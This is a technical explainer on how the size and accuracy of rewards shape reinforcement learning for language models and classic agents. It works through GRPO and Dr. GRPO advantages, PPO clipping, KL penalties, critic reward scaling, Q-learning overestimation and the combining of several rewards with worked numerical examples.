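# How the size and accuracy of rewards affect what reinforcement learning teaches a model

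## How a reward becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. A grader gives each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write a good answer for the model to copy. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers at first applied learning from human preferences mostly to control problems, and that the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Everything a model learns at this stage depends on the scores, so their size and accuracy matter.

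Before reinforcement learning, a language model has usually learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text and then to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company DeepSeek still described fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard recipe. It used an ordinary optimisation procedure and credited essentially all of the model's gains to better training tasks and environments.

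Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it can be seen as a rule that gives every possible output a probability. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A rollout is one complete answer or attempt sampled from the policy during training, and its reward is the number the grader gives it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made this kind of training popular for reasoning models, each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512 rewards.

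### Where the number comes from

For a maths problem with a known answer, the grader can be a short program that extracts the final answer from the rollout and compares it with the key. For code, it can run a set of tests. Such a grader is called a verifier, and training on its scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to Tülu 3, an earlier training recipe, and count proof checkers and some language models as verifiers, so long as they check an output against something fixed. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This gives the model little information, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with just a correctness reward and a reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

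Most of what people want from an assistant can't be checked against an answer key. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this in two steps, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model on them. Then they use the reward model's scores to train the policy. Developers usually train the reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Only the gaps are meaningful, because the comparisons don't determine where zero lies.

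A third option is to ask a language model, called a judge, to grade the rollout directly. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a fixed model reads the prompt, the rollout and a reference answer, then gives a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The graders in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) score a research report from 0 to 4 on each criterion in a list, then take an average weighted by the importance of each criterion.

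In real training runs, the reward is often a sum of scores from very different graders, and someone has to decide how much each should count. DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, for example, used rule-based verifiers for reasoning problems, one reward model for helpfulness (trained on 66,000 pairs of answers), another for safety (trained on 106,000 labelled prompts), and a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The code added up whichever of these rewards applied.

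### The update

Training aims to raise the average reward of the policy's outputs. The obvious difficulty is that a test suite or a human preference is not a smooth function of the model's parameters, so one cannot simply ask how the reward would change if a parameter moved a little. What does change smoothly is the probability of each output. Policy-gradient methods use this. A line of calculus turns the slope of the average reward into an average over sampled rollouts, and the resulting update is

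$$g \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a rollout, θ the model's parameters and π the probability that the policy gives to the rollout. The term on the right, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make this rollout more likely. It depends only on the policy and the rollout, not on the grader.

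*A* is the advantage, or how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. The reward affects the update only through *A*, which acts as a multiplier. A positive *A* makes the rollout more likely, a negative *A* makes it less likely, and an advantage of 2 pushes twice as hard as an advantage of 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls this multiplier the "gradient coefficient" and points out that supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula with the coefficient fixed at 1, so it pushes every example up equally. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the model itself, and the reward determines which way and how hard each one is pushed.

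Most current methods for language models give every token in a rollout the same advantage. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the update multiplies each term by that advantage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer (later 65,536), and when the final answer was correct, the update reinforced the false starts along with the good steps. The hope is that over many rollouts the useless parts appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects cancel out.

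Subtracting a baseline makes updates less noisy, though the formula would also be correct on average with the raw reward in place of *A*. Suppose a grader gives 11 to good answers and 10 to bad ones. With raw rewards, every sampled rollout gets a strong push upward, and learning depends on the good ones getting a slightly stronger push. Because probabilities sum to one, the common part of the pushes cancels over enough samples, but with a handful of rollouts it is mostly noise. Subtracting a baseline removes the common part without needing many samples. Lambert shows that this leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the output being scored.

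Methods differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is usually run with a learned value function that predicts the reward to come. For a language model that means a second network of comparable size. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, first described in *DeepSeekMath*, saves the memory by sampling a group of *G* rollouts for the same prompt and comparing them with each other:

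$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does the subtraction but not the division.

### Four rollouts

Take one maths problem and four rollouts, of which the first two are right and the last two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Dr. GRPO gives +0.5 and −0.5. Now change the numbers without changing the grader's opinion of any answer:

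| Rewards | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 11, 11, 10, 10 (ten added) | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 0, 0, −1, −1 (one subtracted) | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 (multiplied by ten) | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +5, +5, −5, −5 |

Adding the same constant to the reward of every rollout in a group changes nothing in either method, because the mean shifts by the same amount. Giving right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 therefore has the same effect as giving them 0 and −1. A format bonus affects training when only some rollouts in the group earn it, but has no effect once all of them do.

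Multiplying every reward by ten makes Dr. GRPO's gradient ten times as long but leaves GRPO's unchanged, because GRPO divides the factor back out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the whole update for groups of right and wrong answers. This update points from the average wrong rollout toward the average right one. For the group above, GRPO multiplies that direction by 0.5 and Dr. GRPO by 0.25. With rewards of 10 and 0, GRPO's multiplier stays at 0.5 and Dr. GRPO's becomes 2.5. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, both methods give an update of zero.

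This describes the gradient, but the step that the parameters take can differ. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a run that uses the undivided advantages, caps the total length of the gradient, and then applies AdamW, a common optimiser. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Multiplying every reward by ten from the start of training would therefore change much less than the table suggests. But a prompt whose rewards are ten times larger than those of its neighbours still contributes ten times as much to the gradient as they do, unless the advantages are divided by the spread of the rewards. (The section "Rescaling rewards within a group of answers" covers the drawbacks of that division.) Scale can also be an accident of how the grader was trained, so Razin and colleagues normalised the scores of their reward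 models before comparing them.

### What holds the update back

Sampling rollouts is expensive, so many algorithms take several gradient steps on one batch. DeepSeek-R1's training generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that produced the rollouts, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the same data often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy is to watch the ratio ρ between the probability that the new policy gives to an action (for a language model, a token) and the probability that the old policy gave it. The algorithm maximises

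$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token in a well-rewarded rollout stops receiving any push once it has become 20% more likely than it was when sampled. A token in a badly rewarded rollout stops once it has become 20% less likely. If the token has moved the wrong way, the push stays on.

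On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method with no restraint averaged −0.39, mostly because it did very badly on one task. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that even with clipping, ratios can go well outside the bounds in practice, with values above 4, because an update on one sample also affects others. On the first step after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, and a run that takes only one step per batch never clips. Clipping also doesn't change the advantage, so a large reward still gives a large gradient until the ratio reaches the boundary.

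Current settings vary widely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports bounds of 0.20 below and 0.28 above, which leave more room to raise a token's probability than to lower it. The first stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used an ε of 10, so by the formula, a token's probability must grow elevenfold before the upward push stops. Its developers warned that a low ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

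Clipping compares the policy with itself a few steps earlier. The KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, zero if they agree everywhere, and the penalised objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy benefits from moving away from the starting model only when the added reward outweighs the penalty, so how far it moves depends on the size of the rewards relative to β, the penalty's coefficient. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, outside the advantage formula. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps,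 which constrains the policy very loosely. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a β of 0.1. Lambert observes that many reasoning projects have removed the penalty entirely, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a case where the developers did so for training against a judge.

### The intended reward and the measured one

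The grader measures something close to what the designer wants, such as a correct answer, but not exactly that. The intended reward is the score a perfect grader would give, and the measured reward is the score the actual grader gives. Only the measured reward enters the update. Razin and colleagues call the two a ground-truth reward and a proxy, while Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call them oracle and verifier rewards. The second group trained models on long sums with decimals because a program can compute the true answers, which let them plot both rewards throughout training. In most real runs, only the measured reward can be plotted.

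Gupta and Joshi give the simplest example of a gap between intended and measured rewards. The answer key has "1/2", the model writes "0.5", and a program that compares strings of characters marks it wrong. Suppose this happened to the third rollout in the group of four, so the intended rewards were 1, 1, 1, 0 but the measured rewards were 1, 1, 0, 0. The intended rewards would have produced GRPO advantages of about +0.58 for each of the three right answers and −1.73 for the wrong one. The measured rewards produce +1, +1, −1, −1, so the third rollout is pushed down even though it was right. The other three advantages also change, though the grader judged those answers correctly. The first two answers are pushed up nearly twice as much as they should be, and the wrong answer is pushed down less than it should be.

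Whether a reward is accurate depends on what the designer decided it should measure. If the designer wanted sound reasoning but the grader checks only the final answer, rewarding a right answer reached through faulty reasoning is an error. The same grader could be perfectly accurate if the designer wanted only right answers.

This arithmetic raises one question about the size of rewards and another about their accuracy. The first is whether a reward of 0.1 teaches a model the same thing as a reward of 10 but more slowly, or teaches it nothing. The second is whether a policy that gets thousands of inaccurate rewards averages out the errors or learns them.

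## Reward size and noise in systems that learn to predict value

In a game or a robotics task, rewards arrive step by step, and a good move may pay off only much later. The aim there is to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_t+\gamma R_{t+1}+\gamma^2 R_{t+2}+\cdots$$

If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, every return is multiplied by that number too. Policies keep the same ranking by average return, so in theory the best policy is the same whether a point in a game is worth 0.01 or 100.

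The argument applies only to multiplying rewards, not to adding a constant. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it finds the exit, so the best policy is to hurry. If we add 2 to every reward, the robot earns 1 for each step it stays inside, so the best policy is to stay. Adding a constant was harmless in the groups of four rollouts above because each rollout got exactly one reward. The argument also assumes that the objective includes only reward. If the objective also includes a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, larger rewards count for more relative to that bonus, just as they do relative to a KL penalty.

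### Why size matters to a network

Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the return, as PPO's value function does. At each step they compare its prediction for the current state, *V*(*s*), with the reward just received plus its prediction for the next state. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If rewards and predictions are ten times larger, the prediction error is too, and a squared-error loss is a hundred times larger. A learning rate that suited the smaller rewards may be far too high for the larger ones. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) worked out the effect layer by layer in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the returns it must predict, which is reasonable because its weights have to grow as well. The layers below receive the error multiplied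 by those weights, and both factors grow with the returns. Doubling the returns therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers, which they describe as happening "for no clear reason".

The critic's initial predictions also affect learning. A new network's predictions are small and random, typically around 0.01 according to *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021). If the rewards are much smaller than that, the first targets consist mostly of the network's own random output. If they are much larger, the predictions must change a lot before they are accurate. In the Atari game Skiing, which gives a large negative reward at every step, it could take 500 million frames for the average prediction to become accurate. Starting the network's output near the average return removed this delay, and the agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames.

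### Multiplying the rewards by a constant

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested how scaling rewards affects DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic to value actions and a policy to choose the actions the critic rates highly. They multiplied the rewards of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, by various constants and ran each setting with five random seeds. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01, although the best policy was the same at every setting. A multiplier of 1 or 10 often worked well, while several earlier papers had used 0.1. The results differed between the robots and changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. This suggests that reward scale matters because of how deep networks train.

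Rewards can also be too large. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) ran PPO on eight simulated robotics tasks, with ten runs of a million steps for each. Multiplying the rewards by a constant more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper. This worked as well as a more complicated method, dividing rewards by the standard deviation of the returns.

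This is a little surprising, because PPO implementations usually divide the advantages by their spread, which should cancel any common factor. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because an advantage combines rewards with the critic's predictions, and a new critic's predictions are small. Without scaling, the rewards dominated the advantages in the first 100 steps, whereas scaling brought the rewards and predictions closer in size. They left open whether a better-initialised critic would have the same effect.

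### Clipping rewards

A single multiplier doesn't help when one algorithm has to learn many tasks with very different rewards. In 2015, the deep Q-network, or DQN, learned dozens of Atari games with one set of settings. To handle the differences in reward size, its developers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where all rewards are already in that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points by van Hasselt and colleagues' count and a ghost is worth up to 1,600, but after clipping both are worth 1. The agent then learns to collect as many rewards as it can, whatever their size.

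Van Hasselt and colleagues trained one agent to play Ms. Pac-Man on clipped rewards and another on the true rewards, using their own method to keep the second agent's updates from becoming too large. The agent trained on clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the agent trained on true rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

Agents trained on true rewards didn't always score higher than agents trained on clipped ones, though. In Time Pilot, the agent with true rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which is safer and scores more over a whole game. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so they effectively planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead, and the first agent learned to favor the big immediate reward. Clipping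 tends to work on Atari because many of its games are designed so that collecting lots of rewards is a good strategy, but Schaul and colleagues name Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping makes impossible to solve.

### Rescaling what the critic has to predict

Pop-Art, van Hasselt and colleagues' alternative, rescales the critic's targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ. To recover a value in the original units, it multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

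Changes in σ during training can distort the network's predictions. Suppose the mean is 0, σ is 1, and the network predicts a value of 3 for some state. The agent then finds a large reward elsewhere, and σ jumps to 10. The same output now represents a value of 30, though nothing new has happened in that state. Pop-Art prevents this by dividing the last layer's weights and bias by 10 when σ changes, so the prediction remains 3. When the mean changes, Pop-Art adjusts the bias to compensate.

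A small experiment shows why both the rescaling and the weight correction are needed. A network learned to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into their values, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed such a small learning rate to remain stable during these spikes that the network barely improved between them. Rescaling the targets alone allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but each spike disrupted the predictions for ordinary numbers. With the weight correction added, the network learned quickly and kept those predictions intact.

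Van Hasselt and colleagues recorded the typical gradient size in each of 57 Atari games. Excluding the most extreme 5% of games, gradient size varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude with unclipped rewards, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score was +0.4% and the mean was +34%, so a few large gains account for most of the average improvement.

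Because Pop-Art follows recent targets, a freak reward can throw it off. The score counter in Asterix resets at a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. In Schaul and colleagues' tests, Pop-Art's scale jumped repeatedly on this game and the agent's performance collapsed each time. Their own method, return-based scaling, divides the temporal-difference error by a σ calculated from everything the agent has seen so far:

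$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}[R]+\operatorname{Var}[\gamma]\;\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

The discount factor has a variance here because it drops to 0 at the end of each episode. The formula approximates how much the errors vary early in training, before the critic has learned much. The spread of the rewards alone would estimate this poorly because it ignores the discount and any constant offset. The spread of the returns would not distinguish a smoothly changing sequence from an erratic one, although the erratic one produces much larger errors.

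Return-based scaling stayed stable on Asterix. Across the 57 games, with one run per game, it made no meaningful difference to an agent that predicted a single value. The researchers attributed this mainly to the agent's optimiser, Adam, which evens out step sizes as AdamW does. But scaling greatly improved performance when one network predicted ten values (for five discount factors, each with clipped and unclipped rewards). The unscaled losses typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors, and the largest dominated the training of the layers that all ten predictions shared. So with an adaptive optimiser, the relative sizes of signals that train the same network can matter a lot, even though the overall size of the rewards may matter little.

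### DreamerV3

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), reports that this agent, DreamerV3, outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its designers handled the size of rewards in several places. Some of its networks predict a compressed version of their target:

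$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1).$$

This turns 0.1 into about 0.095, 1,000 into about 6.9 and 1,000,000 into about 13.8, so small numbers hardly change and large ones shrink a lot. Unlike clipping, the function gives 1,000 and 1,000,000 different values, and the agent can reverse it to recover the original number.

Because rewards and returns can be random, the network predicts them as probabilities over bins whose spacing grows exponentially. A target between two bins gives weight to both, with more going to the closer one. The loss compares only these probabilities, so the size of the gradient does not depend on whether the target is 10 or 10 million.

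The policy needs a separate correction because its objective includes a randomness bonus with a fixed weight of 0.0003. DreamerV3 measures the gap *S* between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides the advantage by max(1, *S*). Using percentiles keeps a few extreme returns from setting the scale. When rewards are sparse and almost every return is zero, the standard deviation is also close to zero, and dividing by it would magnify noise. The floor of 1 prevents this. When returns span more than 1, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the policy's update roughly unchanged. When they span less than 1, shrinking the rewards weakens them relative to the randomness bonus. The experiments on 150 tasks test the whole system, so they don't show how much these choices contribute.

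### Recent work on the same problem

No standard solution has emerged since. *ARROW* (2026) describes an agent that learns Atari games whose reward scales span three orders of magnitude. The agent learned less well on games with smaller rewards until its developers scaled each game's rewards by its own fixed multiplier. They had tried an automatic non-linear rescaling, but it hurt performance on single games. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), which trains one system on many humanoid control tasks, uses prediction over bins and does not normalise rewards.

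*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) trains three policies from the same critic, so that differences between the policies can't come from the critic. A coefficient sets how strongly the critic's values influence the policy. The average size of the advantage ranged from 0.60 to 14.8 across environments, and without normalisation the best coefficient varied by up to a hundredfold. After dividing by the average size of the advantage, the best coefficient was between 1 and 10 in every environment. Dividing by the average size of the values didn't make the best coefficient similarly consistent. Adding a constant to every value changes the values' size but not the differences between actions, which the policy learns from.

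When PPO trains a language model, the critic predicts the final score from a partly written answer. Prompts whose scores vary a lot between answers can contribute larger gradients to the critic. To correct this, *EasyPPO* (2026) proposes dividing the critic's loss at each point in the text by the standard deviation of the final scores of answers continued from that point. In measurements on a 9-billion-parameter model, with 32 answers to each of 16 prompts, this balanced the contributions of different prompts. A major drawback is that estimating the standard deviation takes many rollouts per prompt.

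### How noise becomes bias

A critic trained to predict an average can cope with noise that is zero on average, given enough data. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, is different. It estimates a value *Q* for each action in each state, and trains towards the reward plus the value of the best next action:

$$R_t+\gamma\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a).$$

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each value estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten usually has a positive error, and its expected value is about 1.54. With two actions it would be 0.56, and with a hundred 2.51. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) explains that Q-learning estimates the expected maximum when it should estimate the maximum expected value.

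Overestimation does not require the errors to be independent or normally distributed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that when all actions in a state are equally good, the highest estimate is too high even if the errors cancel exactly. With ten actions and an average squared error of 1, it is too high by at least 1/3. This minimum occurs when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and one is too low by 3. Both random rewards and a network's imperfect fit can cause such errors.

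The overestimate then spreads, because it becomes part of the target for the previous state. If fresh errors like those in the ten-action example arose in every state, with γ at 0.99, the estimates would settle about 152 too high. Overestimation does harm when some estimates are noisier than others, because it can then change the ranking of actions. An equal overestimate everywhere would leave the ranking the same. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) gives an example where moving right ends the game and moving left leads at random to one of many further states. Neither move earns an immediate reward. Early in training, Q-learning wrongly goes left with high probability, because taking the maximum over noisy estimates makes the states there look valuable.

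Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates. It uses one to choose the action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action that looks best in the first set by chance will not, on average, be overestimated in the second. In the example with ten worthless actions, the expected estimate for the chosen action falls from 1.54 to 0.

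DQN's successor, Double DQN, chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with an older copy. Since the two networks share most of their training, their errors are likely to overlap, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the method only partly removes the bias. Double Q-learning can also underestimate values. When actions differ in true value, the first set of estimates sometimes picks an inferior one and the second gives that action's lower value, so the result is slightly too low on average. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) adds that, in a simple model of these errors, the estimates can settle at more than one set of values.

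Averaging several estimates before taking the maximum reduces overestimation bias but can't eliminate it, according to *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020). Maxmin Q-learning instead takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. TD3, a successor to DDPG, similarly uses the lower of two critics' predictions.

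## Rescaling rewards within a group of answers

GRPO trains without a critic, so it doesn't need to predict large returns. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards. But this division causes a problem when a reward has a large part and a small part, because the weight of the small part then depends on what else varies in the group.

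### A bonus of 0.02

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.02 as a tie-breaker if it is brief. On an easy problem, all eight rollouts are correct and four of them are brief. Four rewards are 1.02 and four are 1, so the mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01. GRPO gives the brief answers an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Correct and wrong answers would get these same advantages if half the group were correct, so the update discourages the longer answers as strongly as if they were wrong.

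On a harder problem, four rollouts are right and four are wrong, and half of each are brief:

| Rollouts (two of each) | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and brief | 1.02 | +1.02 | +0.51 |
| Right and long | 1.00 | +0.98 | +0.49 |
| Wrong and brief | 0.02 | −0.98 | −0.49 |
| Wrong and long | 0.00 | −1.02 | −0.51 |

Here being brief raises GRPO's advantage by about 0.04. On the easy problem it raised it by 2, which is 50 times as much. A smaller bonus would not fix this. If the developer cut it to 0.0002, the advantages on the easy problem would still be +1 and −1, and the ratio between the two problems would grow to 5,000. (Implementations often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it only matters when the spread is about as small as the constant.)

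The balance also shifts during training. As the model improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, and the rewards within those groups differ only by brevity. The pressure to be brief therefore grows even though the reward function stays the same.

### Groups with identical rewards

Without the bonus, all eight rewards on the easy problem would be 1, so the reward would produce no gradient, just as when every rollout fails. The model would learn nothing from the eight rollouts, even though they would take as much compute as any others.

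DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, filters out groups like these. But a filter based on total reward would keep the easy group, because the brevity bonus makes the rewards in that group differ.

Groups with little or no reward variance can also do some harm. If the training objective includes a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness, those terms produce a gradient even when the rewards don't. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured both gradients. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the other two terms stayed about the same, so those terms made up a larger share of the update on low-variance prompts. The paper argues that this is how models drift into stock reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the prompt.

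Their own filter is stricter than DAPO's. It ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the fewest top-ranked prompts that cover a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. (They treat DAPO's filter as the limiting case of 100%, which drops only the groups with no variance.) They tested their filter with a 3-billion-parameter model on two grid games and two kinds of maths problem. The average best success rate rose from 67.5% to 71.2% with GRPO and from 67.4% to 70.3% with DAPO, though GRPO did 3 points worse on one of the games. They also ranked the prompts by variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. Performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

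### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the brevity example, being brief is then worth 0.02 on both problems, as the developer intended.

Leaving out the division also changes how much each prompt counts. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work showing that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The multipliers that Bay and Yearick derived are 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it for an evenly split group, and 0.33 and 0.11 for a group with one right answer out of eight. The lopsided group therefore counts for 66% as much as the even one with the division, and 44% without it. This extra weight may not be a fault, since a hard problem that the model solved once in eight tries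 may be one of the most useful in the batch.

Leaving out the division can also keep the model from ever learning a behaviour that carries only a small reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, saw an extreme case when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model called the right tools with the right parameters. The other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 if not. Before training, 4.7% of the model's outputs had the required format. Averaged over five runs, GRPO raised this to 76.3%, while GRPO without the division lowered it to 0%. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it.

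Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The brevity example suggests another possible reason, which they did not test. When all the tool calls in a group earn the same score for correctness, the division makes any difference in format count about as much as the differences in correctness elsewhere in the batch. Without the division, the difference in format stays small by comparison.

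In Wang and colleagues' unfiltered runs, the success rates of GRPO and Dr. GRPO were within one percentage point of each other on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, FrozenLake, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO reached 23.2%. FrozenLake is a game in which the agent slips at random and earns a reward only for reaching the goal. Dr. GRPO also averages the loss over tokens differently, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation may not explain the whole gap.

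### Several rewards added together

Developers often add up rewards for correctness, format, length and so on, then apply GRPO to the total. For two rewards, a little algebra shows what this does:

$$A \;=\; \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma}\,A_1+\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma}\,A_2 .$$

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the advantages that each reward would produce on its own, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Each reward is therefore weighted in proportion to its standard deviation. On the harder problem above, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the brevity bonus has one of 0.01, so brevity gets a weight of 0.02. On the easy problem, correctness has a standard deviation of 0, so brevity gets a weight of 1.

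A reward's influence depends more on how much it varies between answers than on the range its designer chose. A score from 0 to 10 that hardly varies has less influence than a score from 0 to 1 that varies a lot.

Adding rewards before rescaling them can also erase differences between groups. Liu and colleagues give an example with two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues argue that when one rollout earns neither reward, the other should get a larger advantage for earning both than for earning one. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, separates these cases, giving ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. But Liu and colleagues find that as the number of rollouts or rewards grows, the number of distinct sets of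 advantages it produces is only slightly higher than GRPO's.

Continuous scores have a similar problem. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, prove that once the rewards are summed, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total, so different combinations of rewards with the same total are indistinguishable. If the designer values the sum itself, answers with equal totals should get equal advantages, but the lost distinction matters when the sum was just a convenient way to ask for several things at once.

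### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group first, then adds the resulting advantages, multiplied by whatever weights the developer has chosen:

$$A_i \;=\; w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_1)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1)}+w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_2)}{\operatorname{std}(r_2)} .$$

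Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole batch, so that the advantages don't grow as the developer adds more rewards. This step divides every group's sums by the same number, so it doesn't change their relative sizes. Some runs failed to converge without it.

With two rollouts and equal weights, totals of 0 and 1 now give advantages of −1 and +1 before the last step, while totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2. (Liu and colleagues report 0.71 and 1.41 because they use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) Rollouts still tie if each passes exactly one of two checks, because the two rewards are then opposites and their advantages cancel. Liu and colleagues present a group of three such rollouts as one that GDPO can distinguish, but by their formula its advantages are all zero.

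With both weights at 1, GDPO would give too much credit for brevity. On the harder problem, a wrong but brief answer would get an advantage of 0, the same as a right but long one. To prevent this, the developer has to use 0.02 as the weight on brevity instead of as the size of the reward. Being brief is then worth 0.04 on both problems, compared with 2 for being right on the harder one.

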